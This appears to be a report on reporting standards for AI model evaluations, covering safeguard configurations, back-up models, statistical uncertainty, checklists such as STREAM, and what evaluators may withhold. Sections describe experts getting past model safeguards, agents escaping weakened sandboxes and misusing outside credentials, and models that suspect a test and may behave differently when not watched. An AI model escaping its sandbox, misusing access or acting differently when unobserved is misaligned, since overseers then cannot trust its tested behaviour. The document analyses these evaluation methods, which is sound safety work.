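| System-level safeguards, American models | Off for capability, on for security and safeguards | Off |
| System-level safeguards, model under test | None added | Not stated |

The assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI called it preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they didn't describe. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American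 models averaged 28.5.

These gaps are large enough that the missing details probably don't change the order of the models, but the details matter more for the finding on safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI write that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. If the institutes used Moonshot's own service, this finding covers the model and any filters Moonshot had placed around it, but if they ran the weights on their own server, it covers only the model's refusal training.

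Speed is a good reason for a short report, since governments wanted to know about Kimi K3 before anybody could download it, but the institutes could have added the missing settings in a few lines. They updated the page on 12 August, after the deadline for releasing the weights, but the page doesn't explain what changed or report any results for the downloaded model.

### Filters on and filters off

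In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards only for the capability tests. It left Mythos Preview out of the tests of security and safeguards. Model-level safeguards stayed active for every model throughout the assessment.

When model-level safeguards are active, a model may still refuse some tasks in a capability test, and CAISI doesn't publish how many it refused. The results on GLM-5.2's safeguards apply to people who run the weights themselves. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might produce different results, especially on security and safeguards.

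Turning safeguards on can reverse a ranking. Suppose a closed model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks with its filters off, and an open-weight rival solves 45. With the filters on, the closed model's service blocks 30 tasks. If the filters block solvable and unsolvable tasks evenly, the closed model loses 18 of its 60 successes and falls behind the rival, with a score of 42%. If the service instead passes the blocked tasks to an older model that solves 40% of them, customers get 12 more successes and the score is 54%.

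| Question | Closed model | Open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the models' abilities? | 60% | 45% |
| What does a customer get if blocked tasks fail? | 42% | 45% |
| What does a customer get if a back-up model takes over? | 54% | 45% |
| What could someone do who has the model without its filters? | 60% | At least 45% |

The last entry is a minimum because the rival's 45% may include some refusals, and nobody can guarantee that a downloaded model will keep its refusal training. A minister who wants to know how far the rival's developer lags behind needs the first row, while a company choosing a product needs the second or third, depending on the service.

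An evaluator has to run the test with the filters on and with them off, because the 42% can't be calculated from the 60% and the share of blocked tasks. The model would score 30% if the filters blocked only tasks it would have solved, and 60% if they blocked only tasks it would have failed. Filters aim at the most dangerous requests, which may also be the hardest, so they are unlikely to block solvable and unsolvable tasks at the same rate.

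CAISI tested models on ten ExploitBench tasks with the filters off and again with them on, but it used a different measure the second time. With the filters on, it reported how many messages a model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before it refused or the filters stopped it. This count shows when the safeguards took effect but not how much of the exploit the model had built by then, so readers can't compare it with the filters-off scores of 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

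### Back-up models

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch explanation that when filters detect a request to Claude Fable 5 about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into another model, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. More than 95% of sessions had no such switch. In those sessions, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5, which the company hasn't released to the public.

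Benchmarks trigger the filters more often than ordinary users do. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers and published one blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal against Fable 5.

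Suppose Fable 5 would solve 80% of the affected tasks by itself and Opus 4.8 solves 60%. With 8% of tasks affected, the blended score is 1.6 points below what Fable 5 would get without filters. Counting the blocked tasks as failures lowers the score by 6.4 points. Differences of this size can determine which leading model ranks first. On a benchmark consisting only of biology questions, a blended score might mainly measure Opus 4.8.

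Vals AI's solution is better because readers can choose the score that fits their question. It also takes little work. In the developer interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, the switch to Opus 4.8 happens automatically only if the customer asks for it, and Anthropic labels the affected answers. The interface also distinguishes requests that a filter blocked from requests that the model refused. An evaluator can therefore publish separate counts of switched answers, blocked requests and refusals.

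The counts need a date because both the filters and the back-up model can change. Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made the filters cautious, that they sometimes caught harmless requests, and that it would refine them. It later said that Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 in answering the biology requests that the filters catch. Depending on the date, the same biology question sent to "Fable 5" could therefore be answered by Opus 4.8, by Opus 5, or, once the filters had become more precise, by Fable 5 itself.

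Safeguards can also differ between groups of users on the same day. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover exchanges with contractors, a gap the company disclosed in a risk report. A statement that a model has a filter is incomplete unless it specifies how people access the model.

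### The dispute over election answers

In the autumn of 2026, an argument about configuration reached the national news in the United States. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services on voters' questions, worded as people type them into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported the interim results. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

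NPR covered the test on 2 November in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic's spokesman Michael Aciman replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of the work through the developer interface. The testers answered that they had separately checked Claude's answers through that interface against its answers on the web and found them comparable.

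Neither side gave readers enough information to decide. Aciman said that safeguards "may" have been missing, although Anthropic is in a position to know which ones its developer interface lacks. The testers' comparison was internal, and they called the results "comparable" without saying how large a difference would still count as comparable. Suppose they had checked 100 answers from each version and found 33 errors through the developer interface and 25 on the web. The 95% interval for the difference in error rates would run from about −4 to 20 percentage points. Somebody could fairly call those results comparable, but they would also be consistent with the web version making less than half as many errors as the developer interface.

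The testers' October announcement names the products that voters know and doesn't mention the developer interface. It says the full methodology will appear in a final report in November, after the election. One added sentence could have stated which services the testers reached through a developer interface, whether web search was on and what system prompt they used, if any. A second could have given the number of answers in the comparison and the two error rates.

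They could have anticipated the objection, because companies had raised it two years earlier. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Meta and Google expected the chatbot versions of their models to best reflect their work on voter information. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would come to the chatbot first. Tests through the developer interface are still useful because they show what voters may get from the many other apps built on the same models. A report only has to avoid presenting the results as the answers people get in the company's own app.

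The products were also changing while people tested them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now had registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which works with election officials to collect them. According to Aciman, Anthropic had recently changed the standing instructions in its app to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. An error rate for "October" may therefore combine answers from before and after such a change.

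OpenAI raised a different objection, to a smaller test in which NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for. It said the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) supports the second point, at least for Claude, reporting that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations. A test that isn't typical of everyday use can still show whether a rule against recommending candidates holds under pressure, but the report has to state whether it measured everyday use or behavior under pressure.

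### When to repeat a test on the deployed version

An institute that gets a model shortly before its launch has to test the version it receives. The result is worth publishing if the report labels that version, as AISI's did for Claude Opus 4.5. Whether the institute has to repeat the test after launch depends on what the developer has changed and what the report claims.

If the developer has trained the model further, the institute should repeat its capability and refusal tests, because training can affect both. If only the filters, the back-up model or the system prompt have changed, a capability score measured without them still holds, but any statement about what the public can get from the product needs a new test. If the weights are the same but the host or numerical precision has changed, rerunning part of the benchmark may be enough. If the developer says nothing has changed, the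 report should attribute that statement to the developer.

Running only part of a benchmark can reveal only large differences between versions. Suppose the institute will accept a difference of up to 3 points, and the two versions are scored differently on 10% of the items. Even if their overall scores are the same, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±6 points with 100 items, and narrowing it to ±3 takes about 430 items.

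A small check is even weaker for safeguards. CAISI's private set of dangerous hacking requests has 30 items, so a new filter that lets through 3% of such requests would have a 40% chance of stopping all 30. When the filters change, an institute should therefore repeat the whole safeguard test, preferably with a larger set than CAISI's.

Developers sometimes apply one product's test results to another without retesting. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic applies its results on malicious attacks against agents to Mythos 5 "and by extension" to Fable 5. This is reasonable when no filter is triggered, since Anthropic describes the two as performing effectively the same. When a filter is triggered, Opus 4.8 handles the request, so the relevant result is its resistance to attacks. Anthropic found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 broadly comparable in their resistance, so the shortcut probably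 did little harm. It would have been unsafe for a biology score, because the filter there is meant to switch to a weaker model.

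## How recent government reports and system cards measure up

Neither AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* nor CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 discloses as much as a clinical trial report would have to, but each does some things well. The table shows how fully each report makes nine disclosures. "Full" means that readers can find what they need, "partial" means that they can find only some of it, and "absent" means that they would find nothing in the places they would look. AISI explains most of its methods on a page near the front headed "Reading this report", while CAISI puts its explanations in captions and appendices.

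| Disclosure | Counterpart in a trial report | AISI, Trends Report | CAISI, GLM-5.2 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic chosen in advance | Registered outcomes and analysis plan | Absent from "Reading this report" | Absent; the set of benchmarks changed after May without a stated reason |
| Estimand | What each outcome measures and how authors combined patients' values | Partial: attempts and averaging explained, but not which models the summary's averages cover | Partial: captions and appendix define most statistics, but not which kind of accuracy the scores estimate |
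| Interval | Precision of every estimate | Partial: standard errors on charts, nothing beside the summary's percentages | Partial: ± in the main table and labelled bars in charts, nothing for the one estimated score |
| Number of runs | Patients assigned and analysed | Full: ten attempts per task unless a caption gives another number | Partial: five runs for the automated attacks, no number for the capability benchmarks |
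| Model set | Eligibility rules and flow diagram | Partial: "more than 30" systems in the introduction, no names | Partial: names in the main table, no full list of the 35 models on the ability scale |
| Exclusions | Losses and exclusions, with reasons | Partial: a warning that recent models may be missing, no counts | Partial: a note marks the estimated score, but the "N/A" has no reason |
| Version | The drug's dose and form | Absent, since the models are anonymous | Partial: source and precision of the weights, no file code or test dates |
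| Safeguards | Treatment as actually delivered | Absent from "Reading this report" and the captions of the capability charts | Full: off for capability tests, on for tests of security and safeguards |
| Results for each item | How others can get the data | Partial: one chart has every anonymous model's result on three steps of a simulated attack | Absent |

Each institute could close some of its reporting gaps by copying the other. AISI could state in one sentence how many attempts its models made, and CAISI could do the same in its appendix. AISI could also say, without naming any developer, whether developers' filters were on during its capability tests.

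Conflicts of interest are harder to judge. Neither institute sells a model, but both need developers' cooperation, since only the developer of a closed model can switch off its filters for a test. AISI discloses in its chapter on safeguards that it has worked with leading companies to test their defences, and that helping to fix weaknesses is a key part of its work. So when it reports that some safeguards have improved, it is partly reporting the effect of its own advice. This interest is milder than a drug company's in its own drug, but a clinical trial report would disclose it next to the finding.

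### The Trends Report's summary and its chapters

Many of the people AISI wants to reach will read only the two-page summary, but several of its figures look different alongside the details in the chapters.

According to the summary, AI systems are up to 90% better than human experts at helping with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. This is a relative figure, like the "up to 60%" for science questions. The experts scored 44%, so the best models scored about 83%. The summary calls the experts "PhD-level", and a caption defines the group behind the science questions as people with PhDs or equivalent professionals, for example with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone who works on policy may know the subject well but be out of practice at laboratory work. In the chapter, AISI doesn't state how many experts there were or how many had a policy background.

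A result on people using AI has a similar problem. AISI found that non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as a group with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not probabilities, so how much more likely the AI group was to succeed depends on the internet group's success rate. If that rate was 10%, the AI group's would be 34%, and if it was 60%, the AI group's would be 88%. The passage gives neither group's success rate nor the number of participants. AISI was right to include the interval, which few of its other headline results have, but CONSORT would also require the absolute difference.

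The most striking number in the summary is the 40-fold difference AISI found in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method on the older model, but more than seven hours and a new method on the newer one. The attacks then worked on 98% of dangerous biology requests on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

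Two searches are too few to estimate a ratio precisely. If an expert is equally likely to find an attack in every minute of searching, search times vary so much that the 95% interval for the ratio of the average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The newer model was probably harder to attack, but "40 times" describes only these two searches. The ten-minute result also depended on a working method that somebody had already published. AISI warns in the same chapter that progress on safeguards can look fast or slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse an evaluator measures, and it should have put that warning next to the "40 times" figure.

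AISI also rebuilt the software around a leading model and reports that this raised the model's score on hacking tasks by 9.8 points. In the text, AISI describes this as a gain on the "development set", but according to the caption, the team tuned the software for two weeks on a separate development set and then compared the old and new versions on its hacking tasks. If AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had used for tuning, the 9.8-point figure is too high. The caption is otherwise exemplary and includes the number of repeats for each version of the software (15 and 10), the token limit and the meaning of the error bands.

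Shortening a finding can also make it less dramatic. According to the summary, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every eight months. The chapter gives eight months as an estimated upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace may be faster. Adding "at most" to the summary would have kept the meaning.

These are editing failures, since AISI had most of the missing information and printed much of it elsewhere. An editor could fix them by checking each sentence of the summary against the caption of the chart it comes from.

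### Anthropic's sandbox figures

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again one underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, made the same distinction in its executive summary, where it called them "two configurations" of one model. The executive summary is a good place for this distinction, because a reader who misses it may take a result for Mythos as a description of the product on general sale.

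A widely reported result for Mythos 5.2 comes from a test with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

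The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little. If both models faced the same number of scenarios, once each, the smallest test that could produce these two percentages has 359 scenarios, with counts of 11 for Mythos 5.2 and 12 for Opus 5.5. The 95% interval for the difference would be about 2.6 points either way. Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points. Readers can conclude that Mythos 5.2 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in this test, but not that it behaved better than Opus 5.5.

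Readers also need to know which event Anthropic counted. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) described the result as a lower tendency to escape. But an agent can get out of a sandbox without misusing anything it finds outside. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that also uses weakened sandboxes. In that test, recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

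The 3.1% seems likely to come from this test, and if so, it probably counts misuse rather than escapes. Suppose Mythos 5.2 escaped in 25% of scenarios and misused something in 3.1%. A security team checking whether its sandbox will hold needs the 25%, while a team that assumes the sandbox will sometimes fail needs the 3.1%, or the rate of misuse among escapes, which would be about 12%. Calling all three an "escape rate" would confuse escaping with the misuse that may follow.

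The rates also come from tempting situations that Anthropic deliberately built, so they can't show how often agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary work, where the sandbox may be secure and the task may not require anything outside it.

### Other comparisons from the same release

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark tests whether models can find software vulnerabilities that others have already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Pogorelec gives the improvement as 10.2%, which is correct as a relative increase. The same improvement can also be correctly reported as 8.3 percentage points, or as a 44% reduction in missed vulnerabilities.

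Because the number of vulnerabilities is public, readers can calculate the uncertainty. If each model made one attempt at each vulnerability and the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.0 to 10.6 points, which makes luck a poor explanation. Contamination is more plausible, because published vulnerabilities have public descriptions, and a newer model may have more of them in its training data. Anthropic could check this by scoring both models only on vulnerabilities published after both models' training data ends. Even 400 of these would usually suffice to detect a difference of 8 points.

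A second claim about finding bugs is much harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. That fraction depends on how many other models the firm tried. The result would be much more impressive if it tried ten than if it tried two, because with only two, an untested model might well find some of the missed bugs. Mythos may also have missed bugs that other models found, which the claim leaves out. A fair comparison would include the number of bugs that each model found alone.

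In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with falls of about 60% for hacking and 40% for biology. This helps customers whose harmless requests the old filters stopped. But a 55% reduction could mean a fall from 4% of requests to 1.8% or from 0.4% to 0.18%, and only the first would matter much to most users. The filters may also block less because they have become more precise or because they let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. To check that, readers need the share of dangerous requests that each version stopped, ideally on the same set of requests.

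The system card also describes exercises in which experts worked with the model on difficult biology and chemistry problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, quotes the results. In an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. In an exercise on rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 thought the same.

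Anthropic was right to publish counts, because they show how small the groups were. The 95% Wilson interval for 13 of 16 runs from 57% to 93%. Participants worked in teams, so their answers are probably not independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The counts also measure opinion. There was no comparison group working without the model, and people can misjudge how they would have done without a tool they have just used.

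In the same passage, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The newer model may save experts more time, but it is also possible that the teams were different, that they tried something more ambitious or that the graders had changed their standards. A submission that takes longer to reproduce is also not necessarily better. According to the card, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and that result deserves at least as much weight as the number of days.

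Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that readers can't tell what score would have crossed it. This is like publishing a trial's result and announcing that the drug did not fail, without having defined failure. If Anthropic stated the threshold in advance, readers could see how close the model came and whether the company later changed the threshold.

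### Models that suspect a test

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves well because it treats a situation as a test, it may behave differently in real use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. Specifying that the version was pre-release is good practice, because the figure may not hold for the version that customers use.

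The word "considered" is weaker than "recognised". A model that lists every possible explanation for an odd request will often include a test among them, without thinking it likely. An evaluator should therefore publish the rule for counting a case, with an example of a remark that just qualifies and one that just misses. The rule should also state whether the count comes from the model's written reasoning, its answers or both. Models can suspect a test without writing it down, so a count of written remarks is likely to understate how often they do.

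Readers also need the rate in ordinary use. If a model says it might be in a test during 96% of tests and 2% of real tasks, it can tell the two apart quite well. If it says so during 90% of real tasks, the remark is mostly a habit. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the test rate alone. Evaluators can estimate the rate in ordinary use by applying the same rule to records of real work, if they have access to some.

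The most useful addition would be a table that combines suspicion with behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 test scenarios and suspects a test in 960 of them. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 3%. All 30 cases could fall among the 40 scenarios in which the model suspected nothing, which would make the rate there 75%. Or none of them could, in which case suspicion didn't hide anything in this sample. Four counts would settle which of these happened:

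| | Misbehaved | Behaved well |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected a test | a | b |
| Did not suspect a test | c | d |

When the model suspects a test this often, c and d are small, so even a reassuring result will be imprecise. If the model behaved well in all 40 scenarios where it didn't suspect a test, its true rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios could still be as high as 7%. The comparison also isn't randomised, so the scenarios that look least like tests may differ in other ways, such as by offering less temptation. An evaluator can do better by making two versions of each scenario, one more realistic than the other, and comparing the model's behaviour between them.

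### Three system cards against a checklist

To judge whether such gaps are typical, researchers need to apply the same questions to several cards. The most developed list of questions for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests in developers' model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Like CONSORT, it assesses how a test is reported, not the quality of the test itself.

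STREAM has 28 entries in six groups, but at most 23 apply to any one benchmark because some are alternatives. For example, an evaluator who uses human graders has to describe them, while one who uses a language model has to name the model and report whether anyone compared its grading with people's. Other entries cover the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The last group covers how the developer drew its conclusions, including what result would have proved those conclusions wrong, whether staff disagreed, and how long they had to interpret the results before launch. Drug trial reports have no entry on interpretation time, but few drug companies analyse a trial so close to a drug's launch.

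*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the three analysts independently compared the report with each entry in the standard and marked the entry as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the disagreements and voted on the few they could not resolve. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

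At least one report satisfied or partially satisfied 16 of the 23 applicable criteria for some benchmark, and eight of these had a full mark somewhere. Individual benchmarks did worse:

| Report | Benchmarks | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-documented benchmark | 11 of 23 |
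| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria for any benchmark. No company printed an example question, fully described how it prompted the model, or stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's abilities.

The counts treat every criterion as equally important and add partial marks to full ones, so 11 of 20 shouldn't be read as a grade of 55%. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and they were checking reports that came out before it existed. But the analysts picked these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare. The results describe practice in spring 2025, and the companies have since released several generations of models.

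One case study compares two OpenAI models, o3 and the older o1. Both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, so a reader of the o3 report would conclude that the new model was no better at it. OpenAI had asked the models to choose the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model has to identify every correct answer. In SecureBio's own tests of that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

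Scores on the easier version may have been too close to the ceiling to distinguish the models. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and it could not have followed a recommendation that SecureBio hadn't yet published. But it didn't warn readers that equal scores might reflect the format. OpenAI did better with ProtocolQA, explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

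Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better on each test, but not whether any of the models was good enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

That comparison is much more informative, but it is unequal on the virology test, where the experts answered a harder version than the model did. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption. Google DeepMind labelled its confidence intervals on the virology test, which neither of the other two companies did. Each company could therefore have improved its report by adopting a competitor's practice.

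Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example question. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan several steps. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a confidence interval from about 34% to 66%, so only a very large difference between two models would be meaningful. One example, with the dangerous details removed, would have shown what kind of knowledge the test measured while keeping the other 32 questions private.

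STREAM needs additions before it can be used for comparisons between models. The checklist has no entry for attempts the evaluator discarded, results for each item or conflicts of interest. It also covers only one model at a time, so a developer could meet every criterion for its own model and still compare that model's score with a rival's score from a different version of the test.

### Evaluation Cards

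The STREAM comparison covers only three system cards because reading one closely takes hours. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used software to check far more results, but looked less closely at each. They drew on public collections of benchmark descriptions, test results and model details to cover 101,843 results from 30 organisations, spanning 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

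The team carried out a preregistered review of research on AI evaluation to decide what a good record should contain. They found 748 candidate papers, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy. The resulting card traces a score to the exact measurement behind it. For instance, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to the firm Artificial Analysis, and shows that the score is accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of advanced problems. Without these details, a reader might compare the score with one for a different subset with the same name.

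The software found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a combination fails if even one setting is missing. If there were five settings and reports included each one half the time, independently of the others, 97% of combinations would lack at least one.

Where the researchers could pair results from developers and outside organisations, the outside organisations had filled in 16.6% of the fields for settings and the developers had filled in 0.0%. The median benchmark record contained 10.7% of the information that the researchers looked for. These percentages measure what readers can find in a standard form. Actual disclosure is probably higher, because some of the missing information may be in PDFs or blog posts and not in the databases.

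Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one organisation, so readers can't check those scores against anyone else's. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5% in 51.9% of cases.

Random error accounts for some of these disagreements. If two evaluators test the same model in the same way, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time. The rest presumably come from differences in versions, prompts, tools and scoring rules. Organisations may also be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, so the 51.9% may not apply to scores from tests that nobody has repeated.

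Even careful researchers make reporting errors. The abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the introduction gives 101,955 results and 12 interviews. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings, but readers can't tell whether the team excluded 112 results and two interviews or forgot to update the numbers. CONSORT's flow diagram is designed to show such exclusions.

### Why developers leave details out

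Developers usually write their cards on a tight commercial schedule. McCaslin and colleagues describe many internal teams and outside evaluators testing a model under intense time pressure, after which someone has to assemble their results before launch. This is a good excuse for skipping an extra experiment, such as repeating a benchmark with another prompt, but a poor one for omitting the number of questions or attempts, which the person who ran the test already knows. STREAM comes with a three-page template partly so that teams can record these details as they work.

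Some details could also help people misuse a model. A description of the exact steps that a model can and can't complete might show an attacker where to concentrate. AISI says it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Developers also worry that published questions will enter the training data of later models. Both concerns apply mainly to the content of the tests, so they don't explain why a card would omit a confidence interval or a test date.

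Paperwork is another obstacle. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, partly because the forms duplicate information already in system cards. Their software avoids this by collecting what evaluators have published elsewhere. The software can't recover the number of attempts if nobody published it, but testing programs such as Inspect already record most settings automatically, and an evaluator could release that record with the scores.

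A developer that runs out of time before launch could also publish the scores first and add the missing details within a few weeks. The card would then need a dated list of changes, so that readers could tell an added explanation from an altered result.

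## What may be withheld, and who can require disclosure

Evaluators may leave details out of their reports to prevent misuse or to keep test questions from leaking. They may also do so because a developer may stop cooperating if they publish too much, or because a government may classify the results on national security grounds. Each of these reasons justifies some secrecy, but the reasons for withholding a test question rarely justify withholding the number of times a model attempted it.

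### What each reason covers

A prompt that gets past a model's filters works for anyone who reads it, and a set of questions and answers about building weapons is dangerous even if it is never given to a model. In its guide for the AAIMES Network, the Canadian government therefore tells evaluators to keep such material from the public. But once an evaluator has published that a model solves 40% of its hacking tasks, it doesn't help an attacker to know that the model made five attempts at each of 30 tasks with its filters off.

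Partial results are a harder case, since they could guide an attacker. UK AISI and CAISI still published a chart showing, for Kimi K3 and other models, the number of ExploitBench tasks in which the model reached each stage of an exploit. They evidently thought these counts were safe to release, even for a model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download.

The risk of leaks justifies withholding a benchmark's questions and answers, but nothing else. It may justify withholding most of them, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar questions and train on those. The Canadian guide concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a benchmark to reduce the risk substantially, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

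Commercial terms matter because an evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre had added Google, Microsoft and xAI as partners and updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator not to disclose details of an unreleased product or the design of its filters. But the number of attempts is the evaluator's own information, and disclosing whether the filters were on doesn't reveal how they work.

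Letting developers block publication would do more damage than leaving out any detail. Suppose several models would each score 50% in the long run, each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, and every developer blocks the report if its model scores below 50%. The published scores will average 52.4%, and readers cannot tell that half the results are missing. An evaluator should therefore disclose whether the developer could review, delay or veto the report.

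Of the four reasons, only national security can justify withholding the score itself. A government may not want an enemy to know, for example, how well a model attacks a particular kind of power station. If the score is secret, the details behind it can be secret too. But a government that publishes a reassuring headline score and classifies all the details is asking the public to accept a number that nobody outside the government can interpret.

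| Reason | What an evaluator may withhold | Statistic, number of attempts and interval | Whether safeguards were on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dangerous questions, working attacks and records of them | Publish | Publish, without explaining how to get past them |
| Leaked items | Questions and answers | Publish | Publish |
| Terms of access | Trade secrets, and an unreleased model's name until launch | Publish | Publish |
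| National security | Tasks, targets and sometimes the score | Withhold only if the score is secret | Withhold only if the score is secret |

California's law on advanced AI has a useful rule for cases where secrecy is justified. A developer that removes information from a published safety document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. An institute could follow the same rule voluntarily.

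### Different readers, different details

The Canadian guide makes openness the default, with exceptions that depend on the audience. The public gets what it needs to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and other evaluation institutes, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including the weaknesses the evaluator found, so they can fix them.

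Suppose an institute finds a prompt that gets a model to answer 45 of 50 dangerous biology questions. The developer receives the prompt and the answers. A partner institute receives the questions and the grading instructions so it can repeat the test. The public learns that the model answered 45 of 50, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%, on one attempt per question and with the filters on. The institute also explains how it wrote and checked the questions, and makes up a harmless example in the same style.

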